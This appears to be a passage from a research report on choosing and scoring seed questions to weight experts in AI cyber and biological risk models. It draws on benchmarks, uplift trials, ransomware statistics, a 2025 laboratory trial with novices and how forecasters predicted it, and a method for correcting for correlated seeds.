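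The analyst has to specify the measurement exactly, including the model version and any limit on tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people drew conclusions about Mythos Preview from tests of an early internal version, which was much weaker than the April 2026 version. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, reports its results as the length of task a model can handle. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI says this limit understates what the best models can do. An expert who did not know about the limit might name a longer task and lose points for misunderstanding the question.

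Benchmarks also stop being useful as seed questions when AI systems get too good at them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solves 89% of the Cybench puzzles, Sonnet 4.6 solves 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solve all of them. An expert can now get the next score right by answering "95 to 100%", without any particular judgement. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's annual AI Index warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". Analysts therefore have to keep moving to newer benchmarks, which experts know less about.

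Benchmark scores are the easiest seeds to obtain in quantity, but a more basic objection to them is that they mostly measure a skill SaferAI's panels do not use. The panels take the AI system's capability as given, so the experts do not predict which puzzles it will solve.

### Dates when AI passes a threshold

In its survey about epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen only after 2030, although AI had already done it.

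The question resolved quickly because the researchers measured the answer. It would have been a good seed question because it was about the right subject, nobody could look up the answer, and the typical answer was far from the truth. But it was only one question, and its usefulness for weighting experts also depends on how many of them gave an earlier date. More than half the panel expected a long wait. If almost all of them did, their answers are better evidence of the panel's shared outlook than of which members to trust.

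Scoring threshold dates before every milestone has happened can also favor experts who gave early dates. Suppose an analyst asks in 2026 for the dates of ten milestones and scores the panel at the end of 2027, when four of them have happened. Those four came early, so an expert who gave early dates for all ten will look good, even if the other six take another twenty years. The analyst cannot just add the other six, because "not yet" does not always determine which bin the answer will fall in. If an expert's 5% value for a milestone is 2029, then at the end of 2027 the answer could still land in any of the four bins.

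The remedy is to ask for the score on a fixed date. "What will the best AI system score on this virology test on 1 June?" resolves on 1 June whether progress has been fast or slow, and the answer is a percentage that the classical model can use. Such questions have the weaknesses of the benchmarks they rely on, but at least they give no unearned advantage to experts who expect rapid progress.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

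Uplift trials come closer to what the risk models need, because they measure how much people achieve with an AI system. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to work on at a computer. Some could use several leading AI systems, and the others could use the internet but no AI. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had results from experts using only the internet for four of the problem sets, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

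The novices used models from the first half of 2025, and the paper appeared in 2026, so for some months the researchers probably had results that no outsider could look up. That would have been the time to ask them for seeds. Eight problem sets and two groups give sixteen average scores to ask about. The effective number of seeds is smaller, because the same ten people worked on the six sets of written and multiple-choice problems. If those ten happened to be unusually good at using AI, all six results would be high.

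Asking only for the ratio would be a mistake, because a ratio of 4.16 could mean a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, and a risk model would treat these very differently. The analyst also has to ask what the trial will report rather than what the true effect is, because a small trial gives a noisy answer. Even an expert who knew that the true ratio was 4.16 should give a 90% range of roughly 2.8 to 6.2 for the result of one trial this size, going by the published confidence interval. An expert who gives a narrower range because they feel sure about the true effect will look overconfident.

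Zhang and colleagues also found that AI systems working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Uplift trials therefore make better seed questions than benchmark scores do. To predict a trial's result, an expert has to judge how good the AI is and how well ordinary people use it, and an attacker's uplift depends on both. However, the problems in their study were questions on a screen, and making a virus requires succeeding at laboratory work.

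For cyberattacks, the nearest match is a trial at RAND, the American research institute. It gave novices and technically skilled participants eight hours to solve hacking puzzles, with or without help from the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. RAND researchers later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, running models publicly available by April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Claude Code solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, at a total cost of less than $20.

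Used as the value of uplift in a risk model, the 2025 result would have been wrong within a year, but it is still useful as a seed question. The amount chatbots helped people in the autumn of 2025 will not change, and an expert who has not read about the trial can still show good or bad judgement in estimating it. However, judging chatbots that give advice may not be the same skill as judging agents that do the work. The analyst should also ask how many participants solved each puzzle, because a ratio means little when nearly everyone in both groups fails.

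Trials are slow, so an analyst who relies on them will get new seed questions only once or twice a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an account of a laboratory trial that took a dedicated team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. The account suggests running such trials every six months.

#### How fast programmers work

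Forecasters have also tried to predict the results of trials that measure programmers' speed. In 2025, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economists expected a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers a cut of 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

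METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the estimates moved towards a speed-up. But in early 2026 it warned that the new estimates were unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The no-AI baseline is therefore already hard to measure in one profession, as Jackson and colleagues expected it would become for attackers. Because the estimates changed, an analyst who uses a result like this as a seed also has to say which published figure will count. Otherwise the question could resolve first as a slowdown and later as a speed-up.

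Programming speed affects two parameters, the time criminals take to develop malicious software and the number of attacks they can attempt in a year. The link to both is weak because the volunteers knew their own projects well, while a criminal is usually working on somebody else's system. Each trial also yields only one or two main results, so an analyst would need many trials, or results for many kinds of task, to get a usable set of questions.

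### Counts of attacks

Security companies publish figures on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims from July to September 2026, claimed by 117 groups, 42 of which had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of the victims. American organisations made up 42% of the victims, and companies that provide services to other businesses made up 34%.

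One such report contains more than a dozen quantities, and a new one appears every three months. No other candidate supplies so many questions about the behaviour of real criminals. The wait for answers is also short. Check Point's figures reached the press in late November, about eight weeks after the quarter ended, so an analyst who interviewed experts in early October would have been asking about a quarter that was over but whose figures Check Point had not yet published.

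However, other companies also count attacks. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported on 9 October that the research firm Comparitech had found 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gave a figure of almost 3,000 on 21 October. An expert who had read either article could have got close to Check Point's total without using any judgement. The analyst would do better to ask about figures that rival companies do not publish. The analyst also has to name the company whose figure will count, because the three totals differ by more than 10%.

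Questions about ransom payments can have very different answers depending on whether they ask for the average or the median. Between the second and third quarters, the average payment fell by 45% to just over $1 million, while the median rose by 167% to $400,000. An expert who correctly predicted that the typical victim would pay more would have been wrong to predict the same of the average. Risk models use average damage, so their seed questions should ask for averages, even though a few enormous payments make averages hard to predict.

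The counts have two gaps that would remain however the question is worded. They include only successful attacks, so they don't show how many attempts fail. They also come from websites where criminals name their victims, usually to put pressure on those who have not paid, so if fewer victims pay, more names appear even if the number of attacks stays the same. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a fall in payment for that same quarter.

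### Incident reports

Insurers see attacks that victims never make public, and they know what those attacks cost. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, a cyber insurer, treats the frequency and severity of losses separately and finds that they have moved differently. Insurance claims are probably the best source of seed questions about damage. They cover only companies that buy insurance, and insurers have commercial reasons to keep most of the detail private, but analysts want figures that experts can't look up.

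Incident reports are less useful for estimating how often individual attack steps succeed. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that the security arm of the insurer Beazley handled about 38% more ransomware cases in the third quarter. Where it could tell how the attackers got in, they had exploited an internet-facing service in 28% of cases, up from 14% in the previous quarter. That share could be a seed, but it covers only successful attacks. Attackers might break in through exposed services more often because they succeed more often or because they try more often, and the insurer sees neither the success rate nor the number of attempts.

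Results also vary widely between samples. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security company, attributes 18% of ransomware incidents to exploited vulnerabilities, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier. The survey covers a longer and earlier period than Beazley's quarter and a different set of organisations, so both figures may be right.

AI developers have the most relevant records, since they can see what people ask their systems to do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, these accounts had used AI for all 14 attacker objectives in the catalogue that SaferAI also uses. Anthropic chose them from a larger number because it had enough detail to classify their methods, so 832 is not a count of attackers.

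Murray and colleagues consider public reports of incidents involving AI too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. Developers have more data in their private records. A framework they cite for evaluating AI cyberattacks, by Rodriguez and colleagues, drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. A developer could give an analyst unpublished totals, and experts could then estimate, for example, what share of last quarter's banned accounts had tried to write ransomware. Such a question concerns the people in the risk model, criminals who have AI, but covers only those who were caught.

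### Which parameters have seeds

The table matches these candidates to the four kinds of factor in SaferAI's models. An entry means that the candidate measures something related to the factor, but not necessarily the factor itself.

| Candidate seed | Wait for an answer | Number of attackers | Attempts per attacker | Success at a step | Damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished benchmark score | Days | None | None | What AI can do alone | None |
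| Date when AI passes a threshold | Unknown; none if the date is fixed and the analyst has the score | None | None | What AI can do alone | None |
| Uplift trial on computer-based tasks | Months; none if finished but unpublished | None | None | Success with and without AI | None |
| Trial of programmers' speed | Months | None | Time saved per task | Time to write software | None |
| Counts of ransomware victims | Up to two months after the quarter | Active groups | Successful attacks per group | None | Ransom payments |
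| Insurers' reports and surveys | Months | None | None | How attackers got in, successes only | Size of losses |
| AI developers' records | None, if the developer cooperates | Banned accounts | Activity per account | Methods attempted | None |

Success at a step has the most candidate seed questions, including the only one that measures uplift directly. Attempts per attacker has the worst candidates, because every figure for it leaves out failed attempts or covers something other than attacks. No candidate measures how many more people would become attackers if they had a better AI system, or how much more damage each attack would do. These are also among the quantities on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most, so a panel most needs seed questions for them.

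All of this concerns cyberattacks. The last three rows have no equivalent for biological weapons, because there are no quarterly counts of attempted epidemics and the computer-based trials provide evidence only about whether people have the necessary knowledge.

### SaferAI's two proposed checks

Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions about uplift trials in advance, but they accept that it is not always obvious how to derive these from a risk model's numbers. A parameter might be the chance that an organised gang gets into a company's network over several weeks, while the trial gives volunteers eight hours with a puzzle. Somebody has to supply a rule for converting the first into a prediction about the second, and if that prediction fails, it will be hard to tell whether the experts' estimate or the conversion rule was wrong.

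A prediction taken from the combined estimate also gives the whole panel one score, so it doesn't help decide which experts to trust. To calculate performance weights, SaferAI would have to ask each expert for a 5/50/95 range on each of the trial's results, which would add little work. Before the RAND trial, for example, every expert could have estimated how many novices and how many skilled participants would solve each puzzle, with and without a chatbot. That makes four questions per puzzle, all about a skill that the cyber models depend on. Filing the predictions in advance would also stop anyone from adjusting the conversion rule once the results were in.

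The other check is a prediction by one of SaferAI's models that criminal groups of middling skill will launch more extortion attacks per group once AI systems saturate BountyBench.

#### Has AI saturated BountyBench?

Published results don't settle this. The scores that Lorenz and Fritz collected in December 2025 came from models released in the first half of that year. Among those they list in detail, OpenAI's Codex agent had the best detection score, 12.5%. In July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page, part of a database of benchmark results, listed ten agents, none newer than mid-2025. Seven of the ten have perfect accuracy there, but the page has results for only 28% of the combinations of agent and task, so these figures are not scores on the full benchmark and don't show that it is saturated.

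Newer models would surely do much better. They have finished Cybench, so it no longer meets Murray and colleagues' requirement that the best systems score well below the maximum. It is less clear whether they would also find nearly all of BountyBench's flaws unaided, because detection scores started so low. Someone could ask a panel to estimate the result and then run the benchmark.

The condition is also vague about whose AI has to meet it. Mythos Preview was far ahead of every public model on *ExploitBench* in May 2026, but criminals could not simply sign up for it. Murray and colleagues advise recording the best open model, which anybody can download, alongside the best closed one. The prediction would be clearer if it named a date on which a model that criminals can obtain passed a stated score.

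#### What attackers did in 2026

Check Point's reports allow a rough test of the other half of the prediction. The table shows the number of victims per active group, calculated from Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025), Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) and *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026), and the figures Davison gives for the latest quarter.

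| Quarter | Victims listed | Active groups | Victims per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 19 |
| January to March 2026 | 2,122 | More than 70 | At most 30 |
| April to June 2026 | 2,139 | 93 | 23 |
| July to September 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 24 |

The number of victims rose by 78% over the year, compared with 25% the year before. The number of groups rose by 38% and victims per group by 29%. So there was the kind of rise that SaferAI's model predicts, but more of the growth came from new groups than from more victims per group. Victims per group may well have been higher at the start of 2026 than in the autumn.

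The groups behind the average also have very different histories. Qilin, the largest group, went from 338 victims in the first quarter to 366 in the third. The Gentlemen went from 40 in the last quarter of 2025 to 339. LockBit had 163 in the first quarter of 2026 but had dropped out of the top ten by the third. These swings probably depend mostly on how many people work under each name, because many ransomware groups rent their software to outsiders who carry out the attacks. A risk model's "attacker" might be the group or the person renting the software, but leak sites identify only the group.

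#### Why a moving frontier blurs cause and effect

Even a clear rise in attacks per group would be weak evidence for the risk model, because AI capability was changing at the same time, as Murray and colleagues warn. If AI systems had stopped improving in mid-2025, analysts could have compared attacks before and after criminals adapted to them. Instead, by the time criminals had learned to use one generation of systems, two newer ones were available.

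In the same months, the police also disrupted some groups, whose members moved elsewhere. Fewer victims paid, and defenders had better AI too. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, conclude that frontier AI makes attacks faster and larger but also strengthens defence, and that the balance of costs may favour attackers. If both sides improve equally, AI could help attackers enormously without changing the number of victims. Sperisen and colleagues make a similar point about hacking puzzles, which have no defenders.

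Analysts could learn more from the attack data by predicting which kinds of attack will grow faster instead of predicting the total. If AI mainly helps criminals exploit software flaws, attacks that begin that way should grow faster than attacks that begin with a deceptive email, whereas a fall in payments would affect both about equally. Beazley's third-quarter figures fit that pattern. Sophos's survey does not, but it mostly covers incidents from before the strongest public agents existed.

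The size of the predicted effect also matters. Murray and colleagues say that unchanged yearly harm figures would be strong evidence against a model that predicted a tenfold increase in damage. Suppose tests showed that AI models available to criminals had saturated BountyBench by the spring of 2026. A prediction of ten times as many attacks per group would then look badly wrong. A prediction of 30% more would look right, but a drop in the share of victims who pay could have produced the same figure.

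## What happened when forecasters predicted a laboratory uplift trial

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result of an uplift trial and compared their forecasts with the actual result. The same people also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak of disease. The trial forecasts could therefore serve as seed questions and the outbreak estimate as the target question. Nobody has come closer to testing experts in this way for an AI risk model. The institute did not weight the forecasters by their scores, but it published enough to show roughly what effect weighting would have had.

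### The trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects laboratory biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters switched off. Neither group received any laboratory training beyond safety. Three core tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one.

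Five of the 76 people with only the internet finished all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. The trial estimates the difference in percentage points more precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, which excludes the ten-point rise that Righetti had supposed for science graduates.

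AI probably did help with parts of the work. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks (the three core ones, a warm-up and a measuring task), and 69% of them grew the cells successfully, compared with 55% of the group without AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

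The team chose the trial's size using pilot simulations, which implied that 18.8% of participants would finish with the internet and 40.4% with AI. Far fewer finished, and at the actual rates the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also left out some of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one process. But the trial may understate what AI can do. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and METR notes that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that wrong advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, had held people back. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of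 those mistakes, so a later trial could find more uplift.

Others object that novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI will help experts first and that experts' uplift matters more. As with the RAND trial of hacking puzzles, these objections are good reasons not to put the result straight into a risk model, but the trial can still supply a seed question.

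### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were in. The respondents had some reason to expect a large effect, since OpenAI's o3 had just beaten 94% of virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

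The table gives the median forecast of the share of participants who would finish all three core tasks, with the trial team's planning figures for comparison. The last column divides the figure with AI by the figure without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
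| Trial team's planning figures | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert fell between the superforecasters and the virologists.

The superforecasters did best, mostly because they were right about how badly novices would do without AI. Like the other forecasters, they overestimated how well novices would do with it. They predicted success rates of 8% without AI and 16% with it. If those had been the true rates, the chance of five or fewer successes without AI would have been about 43%, and the chance of four or fewer with AI would have been about 1 in 280.

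The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from both success rates, yet they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the effect that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling the tasks. This may be an accident of their high starting figure, since a group that already expects 30% to succeed has less room to expect a doubling. Still, the ranking of the groups depends on the question. An analyst who already had a figure for success without AI, and needed only a multiplier, would have got the most accurate one from the virologists.

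The differences between the groups are also uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group. For superforecasters against all the domain experts, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a difference between medians. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples, but this is only suggestive.

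### Who scored best

The trial answered twelve of the survey's questions. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on all twelve, and the best fifth was made up of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Fifteen people drawn at random from the 77 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. This evidence looks stronger than the p-values but is limited, because all twelve answers came from the same trial and anyone who expected novices to struggle would tend to do well on many of them at once. The effective number of seed questions may be only two or three.

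They used the s-score, a rule that rewards percentile forecasts for being accurate and informative. Rules of this type usually multiply the distance between each stated value and the truth by a factor. The factor is 1 minus the stated probability if the truth is below the value, and the probability itself if the truth is above it. An expert whose 5% value is too high therefore gets a penalty of 0.95 for every point of error, because they had given only a 5% chance to a result below that value.

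The classical model doesn't account for how far a forecast is from the outcome, so the two approaches can rank forecasters differently. Suppose two forecasters predict the success rate with AI, which turned out to be 5.2%. Their medians in the table come from the superforecasters and the virologists, and the outer values are invented.

| 5%, 50% and 95% values | Is the truth inside the 90% range? | Total penalty for distance |
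|---|---|---|
| 8%, 16%, 35% | No | 9.6 |
| 3%, 40%, 80% | Yes | 21.3 |

The distance rule gives a much better score to the forecaster with the narrower range, who was nearer the truth. Cooke's classical model counts that answer as a miss, and a forecaster with several such misses would lose nearly all their weight. Virologists with very wide ranges could have kept theirs. The published list of the best fifteen therefore doesn't show which forecasters Cooke's model would have picked.

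Cooke objects to adding up errors measured in different units. This objection hardly applies when all the answers are percentages from one trial, but the total penalty can still depend mostly on the few questions where large errors are possible.

### What weights would do to the outbreak estimate

For the target question, forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median of all 77 forecasters was 0.3%, and the median of the fifteen with the best scores was 0.18%. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths for the year would be 300 using the first median and 180 using the second.

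Using only the best fifteen forecasters is a crude form of performance weighting. Parry and colleagues call the one-fifth cutoff arbitrary, though they tried others, and describe the differences between more and less accurate forecasters as small. The forecasts were so spread out that a random group of fifteen could easily have produced the lower figure. A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more. Fifteen people picked at random would have a median of 0.18% or lower between 20% and 40% of the time, depending on how the forecasts were spread between the published quartiles.

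The classical model would probably have been even less stable, because it often gives most of the weight to one or two people. Suppose only two forecasters kept any weight, one who put the risk at 0.005% and one who put it at 1%, and their ranges were equally narrow. With ten seed questions, a forecaster with two misses can score 0.83 and one with three misses 0.31. The weighted average would be about 0.28% if the first forecaster had the better score and about 0.73% if the second did. The estimated risk of an epidemic would therefore differ by a factor of more than two and a half depending on which forecaster missed one more question about novices in a laboratory.

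Weighting may still be right here. The forecasters who understood the trial best may also judge the epidemic risk best, so their lower figure may be the better one. But the outcome will do little to show which figure was better, as with the institute's earlier question about an epidemic in 2028.

#### After the forecasters saw the results

Three months later, after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The fifteen most accurate forecasters all answered again, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, although only six of them lowered their estimate. The gap between the two groups did not close, so disagreement about the trial cannot have been the main reason for it.

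The forecasts of outbreak risk also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues regard this as growing consensus, but the respondents saw the evidence about novices at the same time as they found out that other people disagreed, and both may have contributed to the movement.

The modest fall makes sense if the forecasters saw laboratory skill as one of several steps toward an outbreak. The institute also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, five times the 5% rate of people without it. Their median estimate of outbreak risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier panel gave for a world where AI let half of non-experts synthesise influenza. The forecasters' answers therefore imply that most of the outbreak estimate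 depends on things the trial did not measure, such as how many people would want to cause an outbreak.

### Why the virologists did badly

The simplest explanation is that virologists are not forecasters. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar attempts succeed, and most people who attempt something difficult without a teacher fail. A virologist who grows cells every week may forget how long it took to learn. The trial team's planning simulations support this. They implied that 58.5% of people without AI would complete the DNA assembly, but 18% did. Hong and colleagues attribute the low completion rates partly to the tasks being much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. They also cite research showing that forecasters usually overestimate the effects of treatments in social science.

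The trial also may not have tested what virologists know. The result depended on how undergraduates behave in a laboratory when they have eight weeks, no instructions and an inventory full of irrelevant materials, which is closer to a question about education than to one about viruses. It depended on the pass marks too, and knowing a lot about viruses would not help anyone predict how those would change. After the trial, but before learning which participants had used AI, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to match what its own staff could achieve with the small amounts of material supplied.

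If virologists are poor forecasters, an analyst should trust them less on every question. If the trial tested something outside their expertise, their low scores should reduce their weight only on questions about novices, and they might still be the best judges of whether a laboratory-made virus would spread from person to person. The nuclear panel on deposition faced a similar problem and used separate seed questions for dry and wet deposition. A biological risk model could likewise use one set of seed questions about what novices can do and another, perhaps from unpublished experiments, about how viruses behave. The survey covered only one trial and 17 virologists, too little to tell which explanation is right.

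Other evidence doesn't support a general rule that superforecasters beat specialists. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war and other causes. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

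These results make sense if superforecasters tend to expect less from AI than specialists do. Low expectations were wrong about benchmarks, where progress was fast, but right about the laboratory trial, where mid-2025 models helped little. If so, the superforecasters scored well on the trial partly because their general tendency happened to suit the question, and the same tendency would lower their scores on the next question about AI benchmarks. An analyst could guard against this by including seed questions about both benchmarks and laboratory trials.

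### The repeat

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that their median forecast for the last trial had been five times too high.

Active Site has since run a new study. Its job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, sought people with little biology experience to work on similar tasks, with or without AI, from 24 September to 20 November 2026. In *Active Site*, a call for fellows from MATS, an AI safety research programme, the nonprofit says it expects a rich dataset from "a new 2026 novice uplift study". Active Site had not published any results from the study by early December 2026.

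The new study may not clearly show which forecasts were right. The institute asked about a repeat with the same design, tasks and number of participants, but according to the advertisement, each recruit would work alongside about 40 others. With one morning and one afternoon session, that suggests about 80 people, or 40 in each group. At that size, a 7% success rate means three people and an 11% rate means four or five, so the two would be hard to distinguish. A rise to 25%, or ten people, would be much easier to detect.

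Before the results are published, analysts can ask forecasters for 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for each task in each group, then score them as soon as the results appear. If the same 77 people took part, the scores would also show whether those who predicted the 2025 trial well did so again.

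## Whether accuracy on seed questions carries over to risk parameters

An analyst who scores experts on questions about a laboratory trial or a batch of benchmark results, then uses the scores in a risk model, makes two assumptions. The first is that each question is a separate test. The second is that people who are good at estimating measurable things are also good at estimating things nobody will ever observe, such as the success rate of attackers with an AI system that does not exist yet. The first assumption is often wrong for AI questions, and there is little evidence for or against the second.

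### One surprise, several wrong answers

Four AI questions from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved by July 2025. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

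| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes have an obvious common cause, because AI developers improved their models faster than most people expected. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all four outcomes would be the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 32,000, which is too low to plausibly blame on bad luck. But if rapid progress produced all four results, their joint probability could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a 2.3% chance was probably wrong, but the four results would then be evidence of only one miss.

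Cooke's calibration score has the same flaw as the multiplication, since it counts every seed question as independent evidence. In October 2026 Calleo calculated how much this matters. In a year when AI improves unusually fast, the true answers to most benchmark questions land near the top of an expert's ranges or above them. An expert whose ranges are right in the long run then gets a very low score because of a single surprise.

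Calleo simulated well-calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. With ten independent seeds, 2.9% did. When the seeds were strongly related, the share was 14% with ten seeds, 39% with 30 and 68% with 100. The share rose with more seeds because the score counted each one in full although it added little information. The score also penalized cautious generalists more than specialists, because specialists already know part of what pushes the answers in one direction, so it throws off their forecasts less.

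### How many seeds a related set is worth

Calleo's formula for the effective number of seeds depends on how strongly the expert's surprises go together. For each seed, note how high the truth fell within the expert's distribution, and convert that position to a point on a normal curve. The correlation between these positions for two seeds, ρ, is 0 if a surprise on one says nothing about the other and 1 if the two always match. If every pair of N seeds has the same correlation, then

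effective number of seeds = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × w]

w = 0.271ρ + 0.214ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + smaller terms

The constants come from the 5/50/95 format and, together with the smaller terms, add up to 1. A set of N seeds with no correlation therefore counts as N seeds, and a perfectly correlated set counts as one.

The first term alone gives a lower limit for w and therefore an upper limit for the effective number. As N grows, the upper limit approaches 1 ÷ 0.271ρ, or about 3.7 ÷ ρ. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of seeds is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. For twelve seeds with a correlation of 0.5, the first term gives 12 ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.271 × 0.5), or about 5, and including the other terms lowers this to 3.6. Both correlations are assumptions chosen to show the size of the effect, not measurements from any AI panel.

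Correcting for correlation between seed questions can change an expert's score a lot. Suppose an expert answers ten benchmark questions and AI progresses faster than they expected, so the true values fall in the four bins 0, 2, 5 and 3 times. The calibration statistic is 8.6 and the score is 0.036, which many analysts would regard as poor. With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the ten seeds count as about 3.5 independent ones. Calleo's simplest correction divides the statistic by 2.9 (the actual number of seeds divided by the effective number), which raises the score to 0.40.

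The standard software for the classical model has a setting, called calibration power, that reduces the effective number of seed questions. The Dutch flood study did much the same when it treated 47 water levels as ten seeds. Until now, analysts had no principled way to choose the number, and Cooke and Goossens discouraged clients from adjusting it to get a result they liked. Calleo shows how to estimate it from the experts' answers.

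Correcting for correlation between seed questions cannot supply information that the questions lack. Calleo also simulated overconfident experts whose ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been. Thirty independent seed questions detected 65% of these experts. When the thirty questions were correlated and held only as much information as about fourteen independent ones, even a correction that used the true correlations detected only 34%.

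### Taking seeds from unrelated sources

The obvious remedy is to draw seeds from several sources. If seeds are correlated only with others from the same source, the (N − 1) in the formula becomes the number of seeds per source minus one. The table applies this to twelve seeds, again with assumed correlations.

| Sources | Seeds from each | Effective number if ρ is 0.25 within a source | Effective number if ρ is 0.5 within a source |
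|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

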